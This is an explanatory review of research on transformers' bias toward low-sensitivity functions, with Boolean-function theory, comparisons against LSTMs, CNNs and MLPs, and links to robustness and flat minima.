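# Transformers' bias toward low-sensitivity functions: the study by Vasudeva, Fu, Zhou, Sharan and coauthors

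## What sensitivity is and what the paper claims

A neural network learns a function from examples. The function might map an image to a label, or a pair of sentences to a yes or no. The examples don't fully determine the function, because a huge number of functions agree on the training data but differ on other inputs. Which of these the network learns depends on its architecture and training procedure. The tendency to learn one function rather than others that fit the training data equally well is called an inductive bias.

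*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025), written by Bhavya Vasudeva, Deqing Fu, Tianyi Zhou, Elliott Kau, Youqi Huang and Vatsal Sharan at the University of Southern California, examines the inductive bias of transformers. The paper reports that when a transformer and another network reach similar training accuracy on the same data, the transformer's output changes less often in response to a change in one small piece of the input.

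The paper compares five architectures. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (word pieces in text, square patches in images) and lets each token draw information from the others through a weighting scheme called attention. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. In a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides small filters across an image. ConvMixer cuts an image into patches like a vision transformer but uses convolutions instead of attention.

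A common hypothesis about neural networks is that they favour simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. Testing it requires a definition of "simple". One well-studied definition breaks a function into components, much as a sound can be broken into frequencies, and counts the function as simple if the low components dominate. Spectral bias is a preference for functions that are simple in this sense. The low components are low frequencies when the input is continuous and low-degree polynomials when the input is a string of bits. Vasudeva and colleagues use sensitivity instead, partly because estimating it takes little computation. The number of components doubles with every added bit, so a function of 40 bits has about a trillion of them, whereas sensitivity can be estimated from a sample of inputs and some random changes to them.

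### Sensitivity on strings of bits

The notion comes from the study of Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits and return a single bit. It helps to write the two values of a bit as +1 and −1. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of single-bit flips that change the output:

s(f, x) = number of positions i where f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

Average sensitivity is the mean of this count over all 2ⁿ inputs:

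AS(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(f, x)

Average sensitivity ranges from 0 for a constant function to n, the number of input bits. Dividing it by n gives the normalized version, which is the chance that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output.

For example, on three-bit inputs, the function that copies the first bit has sensitivity 1 at every input, because only flipping that bit changes the output. Parity, which records whether the number of −1s is even or odd, has an average sensitivity of 3, the maximum, because every flip changes it. Majority falls in between. On the two inputs where all three bits agree, no single flip changes the result, so the sensitivity is 0. On the other six, flipping either of the two bits that agree changes the result, so the sensitivity is 2. The average is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

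| Function of three bits | As a polynomial | Degree | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 0.5(x₁x₂x₃) | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Parity | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The polynomials in the table show why sensitivity is related to simplicity. Every Boolean function has exactly one such expression, a sum of products in which no variable appears squared, and its squared coefficients add up to 1. Majority has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3, each with a squared coefficient of 0.25. Multiplying each squared coefficient by the degree of its term and adding the results gives 3 × 1 × 0.25 + 1 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, the same number that came from counting flips.

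This holds for every Boolean function. Flipping x₁ reverses the sign of each term that contains x₁ and leaves the other terms alone, and the squared coefficients of the reversed terms add up to the probability that the flip changes the output. In majority, x₁ appears in two terms, so that probability is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. This matches a direct count, since flipping x₁ changes the majority exactly when the other two bits disagree, which happens half the time. Summing the probabilities over all the bits counts a term of degree k once for each of its k variables, which is why each term is weighted by its degree. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, describe average sensitivity as a measure of a function's "average degree".

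So a function with low average sensitivity has most of its weight on low-degree terms. For example, if the average sensitivity is 2, terms of degree 20 or more have at most a tenth of the weight, however long the input is.

It doesn't follow that the degree itself is low. Consider the function that returns "true" only if all ten of its bits are true. Almost no input is anywhere near the boundary, so the average sensitivity is about 0.02, and yet the polynomial has degree 10. To bound the degree one needs the maximum sensitivity, the largest value of s(f, x) at any input, which for this function is also 10. The relevant theorem is due to Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*:

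degree(f) ≤ (maximum sensitivity of f)²

Majority satisfies the bound, since 3 ≤ 4. Huang's short proof settled a conjecture that had stood for almost thirty years. The bit strings can be seen as corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit. Gotsman and Linial showed in 1992 that the bound holds if, in any set containing more than half of the corners, some corner has at least √n neighbours inside the set. Huang proved this by giving each edge a plus or minus sign so that the resulting matrix has only two eigenvalues, √n and −√n, each accounting for half of the dimensions. By a standard theorem, the part of the matrix for any set of more than half the corners then has an eigenvalue of at least √n. That eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of neighbours any corner has inside the set, so some corner has at least √n of them.

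This result placed sensitivity in a family of complexity measures, each of which is bounded by a power of any other. Another member is the depth of the shallowest decision tree, a procedure that computes the function by reading one input bit at a time. Sensitivity's place in this family is the main justification for calling a preference for low sensitivity a simplicity bias. But the justification is stronger for maximum sensitivity than for average sensitivity, which is what the experiments on transformers estimate.

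### Transformers and LSTMs on Boolean tasks

The paper's direct precursor is *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, by Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022). They wanted to explain why transformers had displaced LSTMs in practice, even though LSTMs match or beat them on nearly all the artificial languages that theorists like to test, including parity. One possible explanation is that transformers are more strongly biased toward simple functions.

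They first looked at untrained networks. They drew the weights at random and measured the normalized average sensitivity of the function each network computed, mostly on strings of 20 bits, with 75 to 1,000 networks per configuration. When they drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers clustered at very low values. The LSTMs did so much less, though even they came in below 0.5, the expected value for a random Boolean function. They also searched for parity, which is one of about 4.3 billion functions of five bits. Roughly one in 30,000 of 10 million small random LSTMs computed it, while none of 10 million random transformers did.

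Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that untrained networks matter because random weights define a prior over functions. If training behaves roughly like redrawing the weights until the network fits the data, it will tend to find functions that are common under the prior. They cite earlier evidence that ordinary gradient training does behave roughly like that. However, the gap between the architectures was widest for weights that nobody would start from. Under the initialization schemes that practitioners use, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

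The experiments with trained networks avoid this problem. Bhattamishra and colleagues built datasets of 1,000 strings of 40 bits, labelled each string by a coin flip, and trained both architectures until they made no errors. With random labels there is no right answer on unseen strings, so a network's behaviour there reflects its own bias. Both architectures began with low-sensitivity functions and moved to more sensitive ones during training, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity. The ordering was the same across 15 datasets with 100 trained models each.

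They then tested the models on tasks that do have a right answer. Sparse parity means computing the parity of a few hidden bits within a longer string. For 4 hidden bits out of 40, the normalized sensitivity is 0.1, compared with 1 for the parity of all 40. Given 30,000 examples, transformers learned sparse parity even when 5 to 20 percent of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs memorized the training set but stayed near 50 percent accuracy, which is chance, on new strings. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled with it.

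Another experiment combined both tasks in one dataset of 30-bit strings, where the first bit determined whether the label was the full parity or the parity of 4 bits. LSTMs fitted all the training data but generalized only on the full parity. Transformers reached about 75 percent training accuracy, as expected from a network that learns the 4-bit parity and performs at chance on the full parity. On new strings, they were near perfect on the 4-bit parity and at chance on the full parity.

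Bhattamishra and colleagues deny that low-sensitivity bias directly accounts for the success on sparse parity, and they report that transformers also overfit when the training set shrinks to 1,000 examples. Two of their results went against the hypothesis. When they padded the strings with irrelevant symbols so that the lengths varied, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well. And on two datasets of real reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative, transformers did not learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

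### From Boolean functions to images and text

That last result left open whether the bias exists outside the Boolean setting, a question Vasudeva and colleagues took up. They posted a first version of their paper, *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, in March 2024. They posted a revision under the present title in February 2025, and it appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The first version already had the comparisons with LSTMs, MLPs and CNNs, the experiments on robustness, and a short section on flat minima. The revision added ConvMixer, large pre-trained models on the ImageNet image collection, the experiments on grokking, and a theorem that links sensitivity to robustness.

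The study is part of a wider line of research by Sharan, the senior author. In the abstract of a December 2024 talk, *Using Algorithms to Understand Transformers (and Using Transformers to Understand Algorithms)*, Sharan (2024) describes using tools from optimization theory, Fourier transforms and Boolean function analysis to work out how transformers solve basic tasks such as linear regression and addition.

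In the order of the 2025 version, Vasudeva and colleagues claim the following:

1. On bit strings, a simplified transformer provably has a weak form of spectral bias, and a function with low maximum sensitivity provably keeps its output more often when noise hits the input.
2. Sensitivity carries over to images and text if one disturbs a single token at a time. On synthetic data, a small attention model learns the less sensitive of two equally accurate rules, even when the other rule depends on fewer distinct tokens.
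3. Vision transformers have lower sensitivity than MLPs, CNNs and ConvMixer at comparable training accuracy.
4. On language tasks transformers have lower sensitivity than LSTMs. They are also about equally sensitive to all positions in a text, while LSTMs react most to the latest tokens.
5. Lower sensitivity goes with better accuracy on corrupted images, and training a transformer to be less sensitive improves that accuracy further.
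6. Lower sensitivity goes with flatter minima, which are trained solutions whose outputs change little when someone slightly perturbs the weights.
7. Sensitivity tracks hidden progress during grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its ceiling.

The wording of claims 5 and 6 varies somewhat. The introduction uses "correlate" to describe how lower sensitivity relates to robustness and flatness, while the headings of the later sections use "lead to". The 2024 version went further and presented the training experiment in claim 5 as a way to establish a "causal connection" between sensitivity and robustness. The revision changed this to "concrete connection".

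## How to measure sensitivity and compare architectures

On a string of bits, the smallest possible change is a single flip. Patches of an image and words in a sentence have no such smallest change, so Vasudeva and colleagues had to choose one. They add random noise to one token and check whether the model's prediction changes. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train the models on the same data until their training accuracies are similar.
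2. Take a training example and record a model's prediction.
3. Add Gaussian noise to one token, leave the others alone, and run the model again. If the prediction differs, count a flip.
4. Restore that token and repeat with the next one, until every token has had its turn.
5. Divide the number of flips by the number of tokens, and average over the training examples.

As a formula, for a model Φ and inputs X with T tokens:

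S(Φ) = (1/T) · E[ Σᵢ 1(Φ(X) ≠ Φ(X with noise in token i)) ]

Here Φ(X) is the predicted class, 1(…) equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over training examples and draws of noise. So S is the chance that noise in one random token changes the prediction. S is the counterpart of normalized average sensitivity on bit strings. For images, Vasudeva and coauthors drew the noise five times per patch and used about 30 percent of the training data.

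Adding noise to a token produces perturbed tokens centred on the original, and the noise variance controls how far they are from it. Replacing the token with a random one would follow the Boolean definition most literally, but that definition compares an input with its nearest neighbours, and a random patch from another image may be far from the original.

The noise had a variance of 1 for CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object), 5 for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and 15 for ImageNet and for text. A text model represents each word piece by a list of numbers, its embedding. If those numbers were large, the noise would be small in comparison and the model would look insensitive. To prevent this, Vasudeva and colleagues first normalize the embeddings to a variance of about 1. Noise with a variance of 15 then has a standard deviation almost four times that of the embeddings,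 so adding it is closer to deleting a word than to changing it slightly. They also tried a variance of 4, which still gives noise with twice the standard deviation of the embeddings, and the architectures came out in the same order.

Vasudeva et al. measure sensitivity on training data because they want to know which function a model learns when it fits that data. Models also differ in how well they generalize, and measuring on test data could confound this difference with the bias under study. The result is narrower as a consequence, because this metric covers only the neighbourhood of the training examples, while Boolean sensitivity averages over all possible inputs.

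Finally, they use the same optimizer within each comparison, because an optimizer can have its own bias. They trained all the small image models with stochastic gradient descent and all the text models with AdamW. A vision transformer trained with Adam instead had only slightly higher sensitivity.

### Low sensitivity or few tokens?

A Boolean function that depends on only k bits has an average sensitivity of at most k, so an apparent preference for low sensitivity could be a preference for relying on few inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues built an artificial dataset to separate the two.

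Each example is a sequence of 50 tokens with a positive or negative label. Each label has one signature token and a larger pool of common tokens. A sequence contains at least one copy of its label's signature token, tokens from both pools with more from its own label's pool, and filler tokens. A model can therefore get every training example right either by looking for the signature token or by counting which pool has more tokens in the sequence. The signature rule depends on two distinct tokens, while the counting rule depends on 32 or 40.

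| Copies of the signature token | Pool vote | Sensitivity of signature rule | Sensitivity of voting rule | Rule the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.2878 | Signature |
| 1 | 12 to 5 | 0.0339 | 0 | Vote |

The token counts determine the sensitivities. In this experiment, a perturbation replaces one token with a random one from the vocabulary. With three copies of the signature token, no single replacement can remove them all, but one can eliminate a lead of 3 to 2. With only one copy, a single replacement can remove it, but none can eliminate a lead of 12 to 5.

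Vasudeva et al. tested which rule a small one-layer attention model had learned by giving it sequences that contained the wrong label's signature token. Accuracy fell to 0 in the first setting, so the model had been relying on the signature token, but it stayed high in the second, so the model had been counting votes. The attention weights and two further variants of each setting supported the same conclusions.

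This rules out a simple preference for few distinct tokens. It is weaker evidence that sensitivity drives the choice, because the less sensitive rule also has the stronger signal in both settings. The first setting has three signature tokens against a lead of one vote, and the second has one signature token against a lead of seven. Gradient descent may simply pick up the stronger signal first. The experiment also tests only transformers, so it can't show that they are unusual in this respect.

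### Images

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10, whose 32×32-pixel images are each divided into 64 patches of 4×4 pixels. Multiplying the sensitivity by 64 gives the average number of patches per image that flip the prediction when perturbed.

| Model | Type | Sensitivity | Patches per image that flip the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 0.3673 | 23.5 |
| ConvMixer | Patches with convolutions | 0.0829 | 5.3 |
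| ResNet-18 | CNN | 0.0827 | 5.3 |
| ViT-small | Transformer | 0.0050 | 0.32 |
| ViT-simple | Transformer | 0.0014 | 0.09 |

ResNet-18 has about 5.3 such patches per image, while ViT-small has about one for every three images, at comparable training accuracies. The two CNNs also differ from each other by a factor of more than four, so CNNs don't share a particular level of sensitivity.

The noise covers exactly one patch, so the test might favour a vision transformer (ViT) simply because it reads images as patches and an ordinary CNN doesn't. To check this, the comparison includes ConvMixer, which reads patches but doesn't use attention. ConvMixer turned out as sensitive as ResNet-18, so reading patches isn't enough to produce low sensitivity. This doesn't show that attention is the cause, because ConvMixer also differs from a ViT in its other layers.

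On CIFAR-10, the ViTs were less sensitive at every noise variance from 0.5 to 10, and the gap grew with the variance. ViT-small's sensitivity stayed about the same with 4, 8 or 10 layers and with 16, 24 or 32 attention heads.

The gap is smaller on other datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ResNet-18 had a sensitivity of 0.0516 and ViT-small had 0.0147, a ratio of 3.5. On Fashion-MNIST, Vasudeva and colleagues compared a ViT with a small CNN and two MLPs that differ in their activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. The MLPs had sensitivities of 0.0559 and 0.0505, the CNN 0.0453, and the ViT 0.0098.

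The CIFAR-10 models all used the same optimizer, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.001 for ResNet-18 and 0.1 for ViT-small. This hundredfold difference could lead to different solutions regardless of architecture. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the more sensitive of the two MLPs had the same learning rate as the ViT and was still almost six times as sensitive. ConvMixer's rate of 0.06 on CIFAR-10 was also close to ViT-small's. So the learning rate probably doesn't explain why some models were more sensitive than others, although it may have affected the size of the gap between ResNet-18 and ViT-small.

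For large models, Vasudeva et al. used 20,000 ImageNet training images to measure the sensitivity of two networks that others had trained. ViT-L/16, a transformer, had a sensitivity of 0.0191, and ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern CNN, had 0.0342. Both had an accuracy of 85 percent. The ratio is only 1.8, and this comparison is much less controlled than the others. ViT-L/16 has roughly 300 million weights and ConvNeXt V2 Tiny about 29 million, so size as well as architecture could account for a gap this small.

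### Text

For text, Vasudeva and colleagues used two datasets in which the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, has about 4,000 training pairs, and QQP has about 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora. They trained a four-layer LSTM and a four-layer RoBERTa from scratch. RoBERTa is a transformer in which every token can draw on every other. They also trained a version of RoBERTa that replaces softmax, the usual function for turning attention scores into weights, with a simpler function, ReLU.

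| Dataset | LSTM | RoBERTa with softmax | RoBERTa with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| QQP | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The LSTM's reported sensitivity of 0.15 on MRPC is doubtful. In the 2024 version, Vasudeva and colleagues plot sensitivity on the training set over the course of training, but the vertical axis ends at 0.05, too low to show a value of 0.15. Even on the validation set the axis ends at 0.08. The 2025 version repeats the 0.15. If the training-set plot is right, the LSTM is at most about 25 times as sensitive as the softmax RoBERTa on MRPC, rather than 75 times. The transformer would still be less sensitive, but the threefold gap on QQP is safer to cite.

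Another weakness is that the study reports training accuracy for the small image models but not for the text models, where it matches only the number of layers. A model that gave the same answer to every pair would have a sensitivity of zero, so a value as low as 0.002 on a small dataset could partly reflect a model that hasn't learned much.

The result also conflicts with that of Bhattamishra and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on real reviews were not less sensitive than LSTMs. They used almost the same metric, adding Gaussian noise of variance 15 to one word's embedding at a time, and two other metrics that replace a word with a random one. Their models had one or two layers instead of four, and they measured sensitivity on held-out reviews. Vasudeva and colleagues got the same ordering on validation data as on training data, and for QQP also with 8 and 12 layers, so neither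 difference obviously explains the conflict. The task might explain it, since judging a review is different from comparing two sentences.

Vasudeva and colleagues also measured sensitivity by position. The LSTM was most sensitive to noise near the end of the text, which makes sense because it has to carry early words in its memory. RoBERTa was about equally sensitive everywhere, except for some peaks near the start. These come from a special marker that opens every text and collects information from all of it, so noise there disturbs the summary the model bases its answer on. The peaks were smaller with ReLU.

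Not all transformers behave like RoBERTa. GPT-2, in which tokens cannot attend to later ones, was more sensitive than RoBERTa on QQP, though still much less sensitive than the LSTM. Like the LSTM, it was more sensitive to recent tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that this is because both models process text in one direction. If so, RoBERTa's even sensitivity across token positions comes from attention in both directions rather than from attention itself.

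### How much depends on the metric

All these comparisons add noise to one token. Vasudeva and colleagues also tried adding it to the whole input, which corresponds to noise stability on bit strings. They chose a smaller variance (0.025 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for QQP) so that the transformer's sensitivity would be similar under both kinds of noise.

| Model and dataset | Noise in one token | Noise in the whole input |
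|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0827 | 0.0172 |
| ViT-small, CIFAR-10 | 0.0050 | 0.0082 |
| *Ratio* | *16.5* | *2.1* |
| LSTM, QQP | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| *Ratio* | *3* | *2.2* |

The transformers are less sensitive either way, but on images most of the gap with other architectures disappears. Vasudeva et al. conclude that token-wise noise is the metric to use, since it "distinguishes transformers from other architectures with a larger gap".

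Choosing the metric with the largest gap between architectures makes sense if the aim is to tell them apart, but citing that gap as evidence that transformers prefer simpler functions would be circular. Another reason given for token-wise noise is that it resembles the Boolean definition of sensitivity, in which one position changes at a time. This is the better argument because it doesn't depend on how the results came out.

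A noise variance of 0.025 across the whole image adds about 1.6 times as much total noise as a variance of 1 in one of 64 patches. Yet the concentrated noise flips ResNet-18's prediction almost five times as often, while ViT-small is slightly more sensitive to the spread-out noise. This suggests that the ViT's advantage on CIFAR-10 is mostly its robustness to noise in a single patch. Its advantage is much smaller when the whole image is slightly noisy.

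A different metric can even reverse the picture. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, ask how much a layer's output can change if someone alters one word in the most damaging way:

WS(X) = max over i and Δ of ‖φ(X with Δ added to word i) − φ(X)‖ / ‖φ(X)‖

Here φ is the layer, X is a text of n words, and Δ is any change to a word's embedding whose length is at most that of the embedding itself. Vasudeva and coauthors prove that for a fully connected layer with random weights, this quantity is at most of order 1/√n, so each word matters less as the text grows. For an attention layer with random weights, it stays above a fixed constant however long the text is, if the embeddings have enough dimensions relative to the number of words.

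The proof relies on softmax, which exponentiates the attention scores before it turns them into weights. A word can always be changed so that it gets a high score with a large share of the other words. Softmax magnifies these high scores until the altered word receives nearly all of those words' attention weight, which changes their outputs. When Bombari and Mondelli replaced softmax with ReLU in simulations, the sensitivity was lower and seemed to shrink as the text got longer. This fits the lower values for the ReLU version of RoBERTa.

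They consider high word sensitivity a strength, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They prove that if a classifier built on random fully connected features can't tell a sentence from a one-word variant with the opposite label, training it on the first sentence won't teach it to classify the variant correctly. In their experiments, a classifier built on attention features often could classify the variant correctly after such training.

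Vasudeva and colleagues reply in an appendix that this is a different quantity, and that Bhattamishra and colleagues found word sensitivity to be similar for transformers and LSTMs. They are right that the quantity is different, but the finding doesn't help them. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured random changes, not the worst case, and one of their metrics was the embedding noise that Vasudeva and colleagues also use. The finding, if it counts, is therefore evidence against Vasudeva and colleagues' own result on text.

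The two papers can both be right, because one takes a maximum and the other an average. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and random noise will rarely point in the direction that captures the attention of the other words. The papers also measure different outcomes, since Bombari and Mondelli track a layer's output, which can change a lot without changing the final label. Training doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. When Bombari and Mondelli altered one token of a roughly 200-token text in a pretrained BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, the internal representations changed heavily after the first layer and still more in later ones. A transformer may therefore be robust to random noise in a word and still react strongly to a change chosen for its effect.

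## How to test what low sensitivity brings: robustness, flatter minima and grokking

### Corrupted images

A network that ignores noise in one patch might also cope well with blurred or foggy images. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 with algorithmically damaged images. The damage comes in five levels of severity, and the main comparison uses level 2. It covers 14 types of corruption:

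- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- Blur: Gaussian, glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost and fog
- Digital: brightness, contrast, elastic distortion and pixelation

The two vision transformers, ViT-small and ViT-simple, were more accurate than the two CNNs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, on almost all of these corruptions. Being more accurate on noisy images is close to what low sensitivity means, so the transformers' advantage on several weather and digital corruptions, which don't resemble random noise, is more informative.

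Still, this comparison covers only four models, and another difference between ViTs and CNNs could explain the result. The models were also weak, with a chart of accuracies that runs only from 35 to 73 percent even though it includes clean images. A CNN trained for *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) classified 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly in fog of severity 2. So the ranking may not carry over to well-trained networks.

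### Training a transformer to be less sensitive

To separate sensitivity from architecture, Vasudeva and colleagues trained ViT-small in two further ways. One was augmentation, which means adding copies of the training images with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 and the same labels. The other was a penalty on changes in the output when one random patch receives noise of variance 1:

training loss = usual loss + 0.25 · (mean squared difference between Φ(X) and Φ(X with noise in one patch))

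The penalty lowered the sensitivity of ViT-small from 0.0050 to 0.0026, and augmentation lowered it to 0.0007. Both improved accuracy on corrupted images, mostly on noise and blur. Vasudeva and colleagues reported in the 2024 version that the gains were smaller at severity 1.

The 2025 version was right to replace "causal connection" with "concrete connection" for this experiment, because training on noise changes more than sensitivity. Yin and colleagues had already explained why training on noise helps against noise and blur. An image contains coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). Natural images are strongest in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong in all frequencies, so noise obscures the fine detail first. A network that trains on noisy images learns to rely on coarse patterns. Blur mostly removes fine detail, so it does such a network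 little harm.

Fog and changes in contrast mainly alter an image's coarse patterns, and training on noise makes a network worse at handling them. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies, a CNN with ordinary training made less than half as many errors as one trained on Gaussian noise. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that noise training also considerably lowers accuracy on clean images.

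These effects also occur in CNNs, so the gains on noise and blur come largely from how noise training affects any image network. They do little to explain why an ordinary ViT does better than an ordinary CNN on weather and digital corruptions, where the extra training also helped less.

A better test would be to train ResNet-18 with the same penalty until it was as insensitive as ViT-small. If it then did as well as the ViT on all types of corruption, low sensitivity would be a good explanation of the difference between the architectures. Vasudeva and colleagues applied the penalty only to the ViT.

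### A bound on changed predictions

For bit strings, Vasudeva and colleagues prove a link between sensitivity and robustness. Take a random string x and make a noisy copy x′ by keeping each bit with probability ρ and otherwise replacing it with a random bit. Half of the replacements leave the bit as it was, so each bit flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2, which is 5 percent at ρ = 0.9. For any Boolean function f with maximum sensitivity s,

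Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x′)] ≤ 0.5 · (1 − ρ^(s²))

The proof uses the expression of f as a polynomial, whose squared coefficients add up to 1:

1. Let Q be the average of f(x) · f(x′). The product is 1 when the outputs agree and −1 when they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − Q)/2.
2. The product of a bit and its noisy copy is ρ on average. A term of degree k multiplies k bits, so it contributes its squared coefficient times ρᵏ to Q.
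3. Since ρ is less than 1, Q is smallest when all the weight is on the highest degree. So Q is at least ρ^degree.
4. By Huang's theorem the degree is at most s², so Q is at least ρ^(s²). Inserting this into step 1 gives the bound.

In three-bit majority, the terms of degree 1 have a total weight of 0.75, and the term of degree 3 has a weight of 0.25. At ρ = 0.9, Q = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.729 = 0.857, so noise changes the output with probability 0.07. The maximum sensitivity is 2, so the bound is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁴) = 0.17.

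The bound quickly becomes useless as the maximum sensitivity grows. Under this kind of noise, the chance of a changed output is below 0.5 for every function, and at ρ = 0.9 the bound is already 0.46 for s = 5 and 0.49999 for s = 10.

Another problem is that the experiments estimate average sensitivity, not the maximum. On bit strings this mismatch is avoidable. Average sensitivity equals the average degree of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. As a function of k, ρᵏ is convex, so its average is at least ρ raised to the average degree. This gives

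Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x′)] ≤ 0.5 · (1 − ρ^AS(f))

This version doesn't need Huang's theorem. It is also never weaker than the other, because average sensitivity can't exceed s, which in turn can't exceed s². Here is how the two bounds compare at ρ = 0.9:

| Function | Exact chance of a change | Bound from maximum sensitivity | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
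| Majority of three bits | 0.071 | 0.172 | 0.073 |
| Parity of three bits | 0.136 | 0.306 | 0.136 |
| "All ten bits are true" | 0.0008 | 0.49999 | 0.0010 |

The theory supports the idea that low average sensitivity makes a function robust to random bit flips, and supports it more strongly than the published theorem suggests. But it doesn't cover the image experiments, because blur and fog don't change patches independently of each other, and because those experiments measure sensitivity near the training images rather than on all inputs.

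### Why low sensitivity might go with flat minima

Sensitivity concerns changes to the input, while flatness concerns changes to the weights. In a linear model the two are closely related. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is θ·x for weights θ and input x. Changing the input by Δx changes the output by θ·Δx. The following change to the weights has the same effect:

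Δθ = (θ·Δx / ‖x‖²) x

because Δθ·x = (θ·Δx / ‖x‖²) ‖x‖² = θ·Δx.

For example, let θ = (2, 1) and x = (3, 4), so the output θ·x is 10. Adding 0.5 to the first input raises the output to 11. Since θ·Δx = 1 and ‖x‖² = 25, the equivalent weight change is Δθ = x/25 = (0.12, 0.16). With the original input and the new weights (2.12, 1.16), the output is also 6.36 + 4.64 = 11.

However, this argument works for only one input at a time. At the input (4, −3), the same change to the weights doesn't affect the output, since 0.12 × 4 − 0.16 × 3 = 0, while adding 0.5 to the first input still raises the output by 1. Flatness depends on what one change to the weights does across a whole dataset, so the argument doesn't show that low sensitivity implies a flat minimum even for linear models, and transformers aren't linear.

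Vasudeva and colleagues therefore tested the connection in ViT-small on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise ξ with a standard deviation of 0.005 to all the weights, repeated this five times, and computed two measures of sharpness:

ShOp = E |Φ(θ; x) − Φ(θ + ξ; x)|

ShPred = E [ 1(prediction with θ ≠ prediction with θ + ξ) ]

ShOp is the average change in the output, and ShPred is the share of predictions that change.

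| Training of ViT-small | ShOp | ShPred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.166 | 0.5346 |
| With the sensitivity penalty | 9.025 | 0.3982 |

Both measures fell, so the penalty led to a flatter minimum. ShOp exaggerates the effect, though, because it depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles ShOp without changing any prediction. The penalty acts on squared differences between outputs, which a network can reduce just by producing smaller outputs. ShPred, which doesn't depend on output scale, fell by only about a quarter.

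The learning rate also differed, at 0.16 with the penalty and 0.1 without it. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found that ViTs trained on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates tend to have lower sharpness. Some of the drop in sharpness may therefore come from the higher learning rate rather than from lower sensitivity.

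More importantly, this compares two versions of a transformer, so it doesn't show that transformers find flatter minima than CNNs. There is some evidence that they don't. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Chen, Hsieh and Gong, which suggests that standard vision transformers converge to very sharp minima by default.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives stronger evidence that simple functions have flat solutions in transformers. It constructs a small transformer by hand for functions of bits whose polynomials have ω terms of degree D. It proves that the transformer's total curvature, which is the sum of the loss's curvature in each direction of the weights, is at most of order ωD³. Part of the network has to compute the parity of D bits from their average. As D grows, the function for this step must oscillate faster between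 the same two values, so small changes to the weights have a larger effect.

They then trained small transformers on random functions of degree 1 to 5, with 8,192 examples each. Both the sharpness of the trained networks and the gap between training and test error rose with the degree. Each function's terms all had the same degree, so the average degree, which corresponds to average sensitivity, rose too. The trained networks were about a hundred times flatter than the hand-built one, so the bound held easily. A high-degree function could in principle have a flat solution that nobody has constructed, but Lintilhac and Shaikh cite Hahn and Rofin's result that the loss landscape is very steep when transformers learn parity.

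### Does flatness predict generalization?

Many researchers believe that flatter minima generalize better. On this basis, Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that low sensitivity correlates with better generalization, although they acknowledge that flatness and generalization aren't always correlated.

For transformers the usual measures give little support to this belief. Andriushchenko and colleagues used adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbation of each weight by the size of that weight. This removes an ambiguity, because one can often multiply the weights in one layer and divide those in the next without changing what the network computes. They tested it in several settings:

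- Among 56 ViTs trained on ImageNet with different settings, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.
- Among 50 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning, it never exceeded 0.04, even on test sets where their accuracies varied widely.
- In a pool of 200 ViTs trained on CIFAR-10, there was no strong positive correlation even among models with the same data augmentation. For one version of the measure it was −0.68, which means that flatter models usually had higher test errors.

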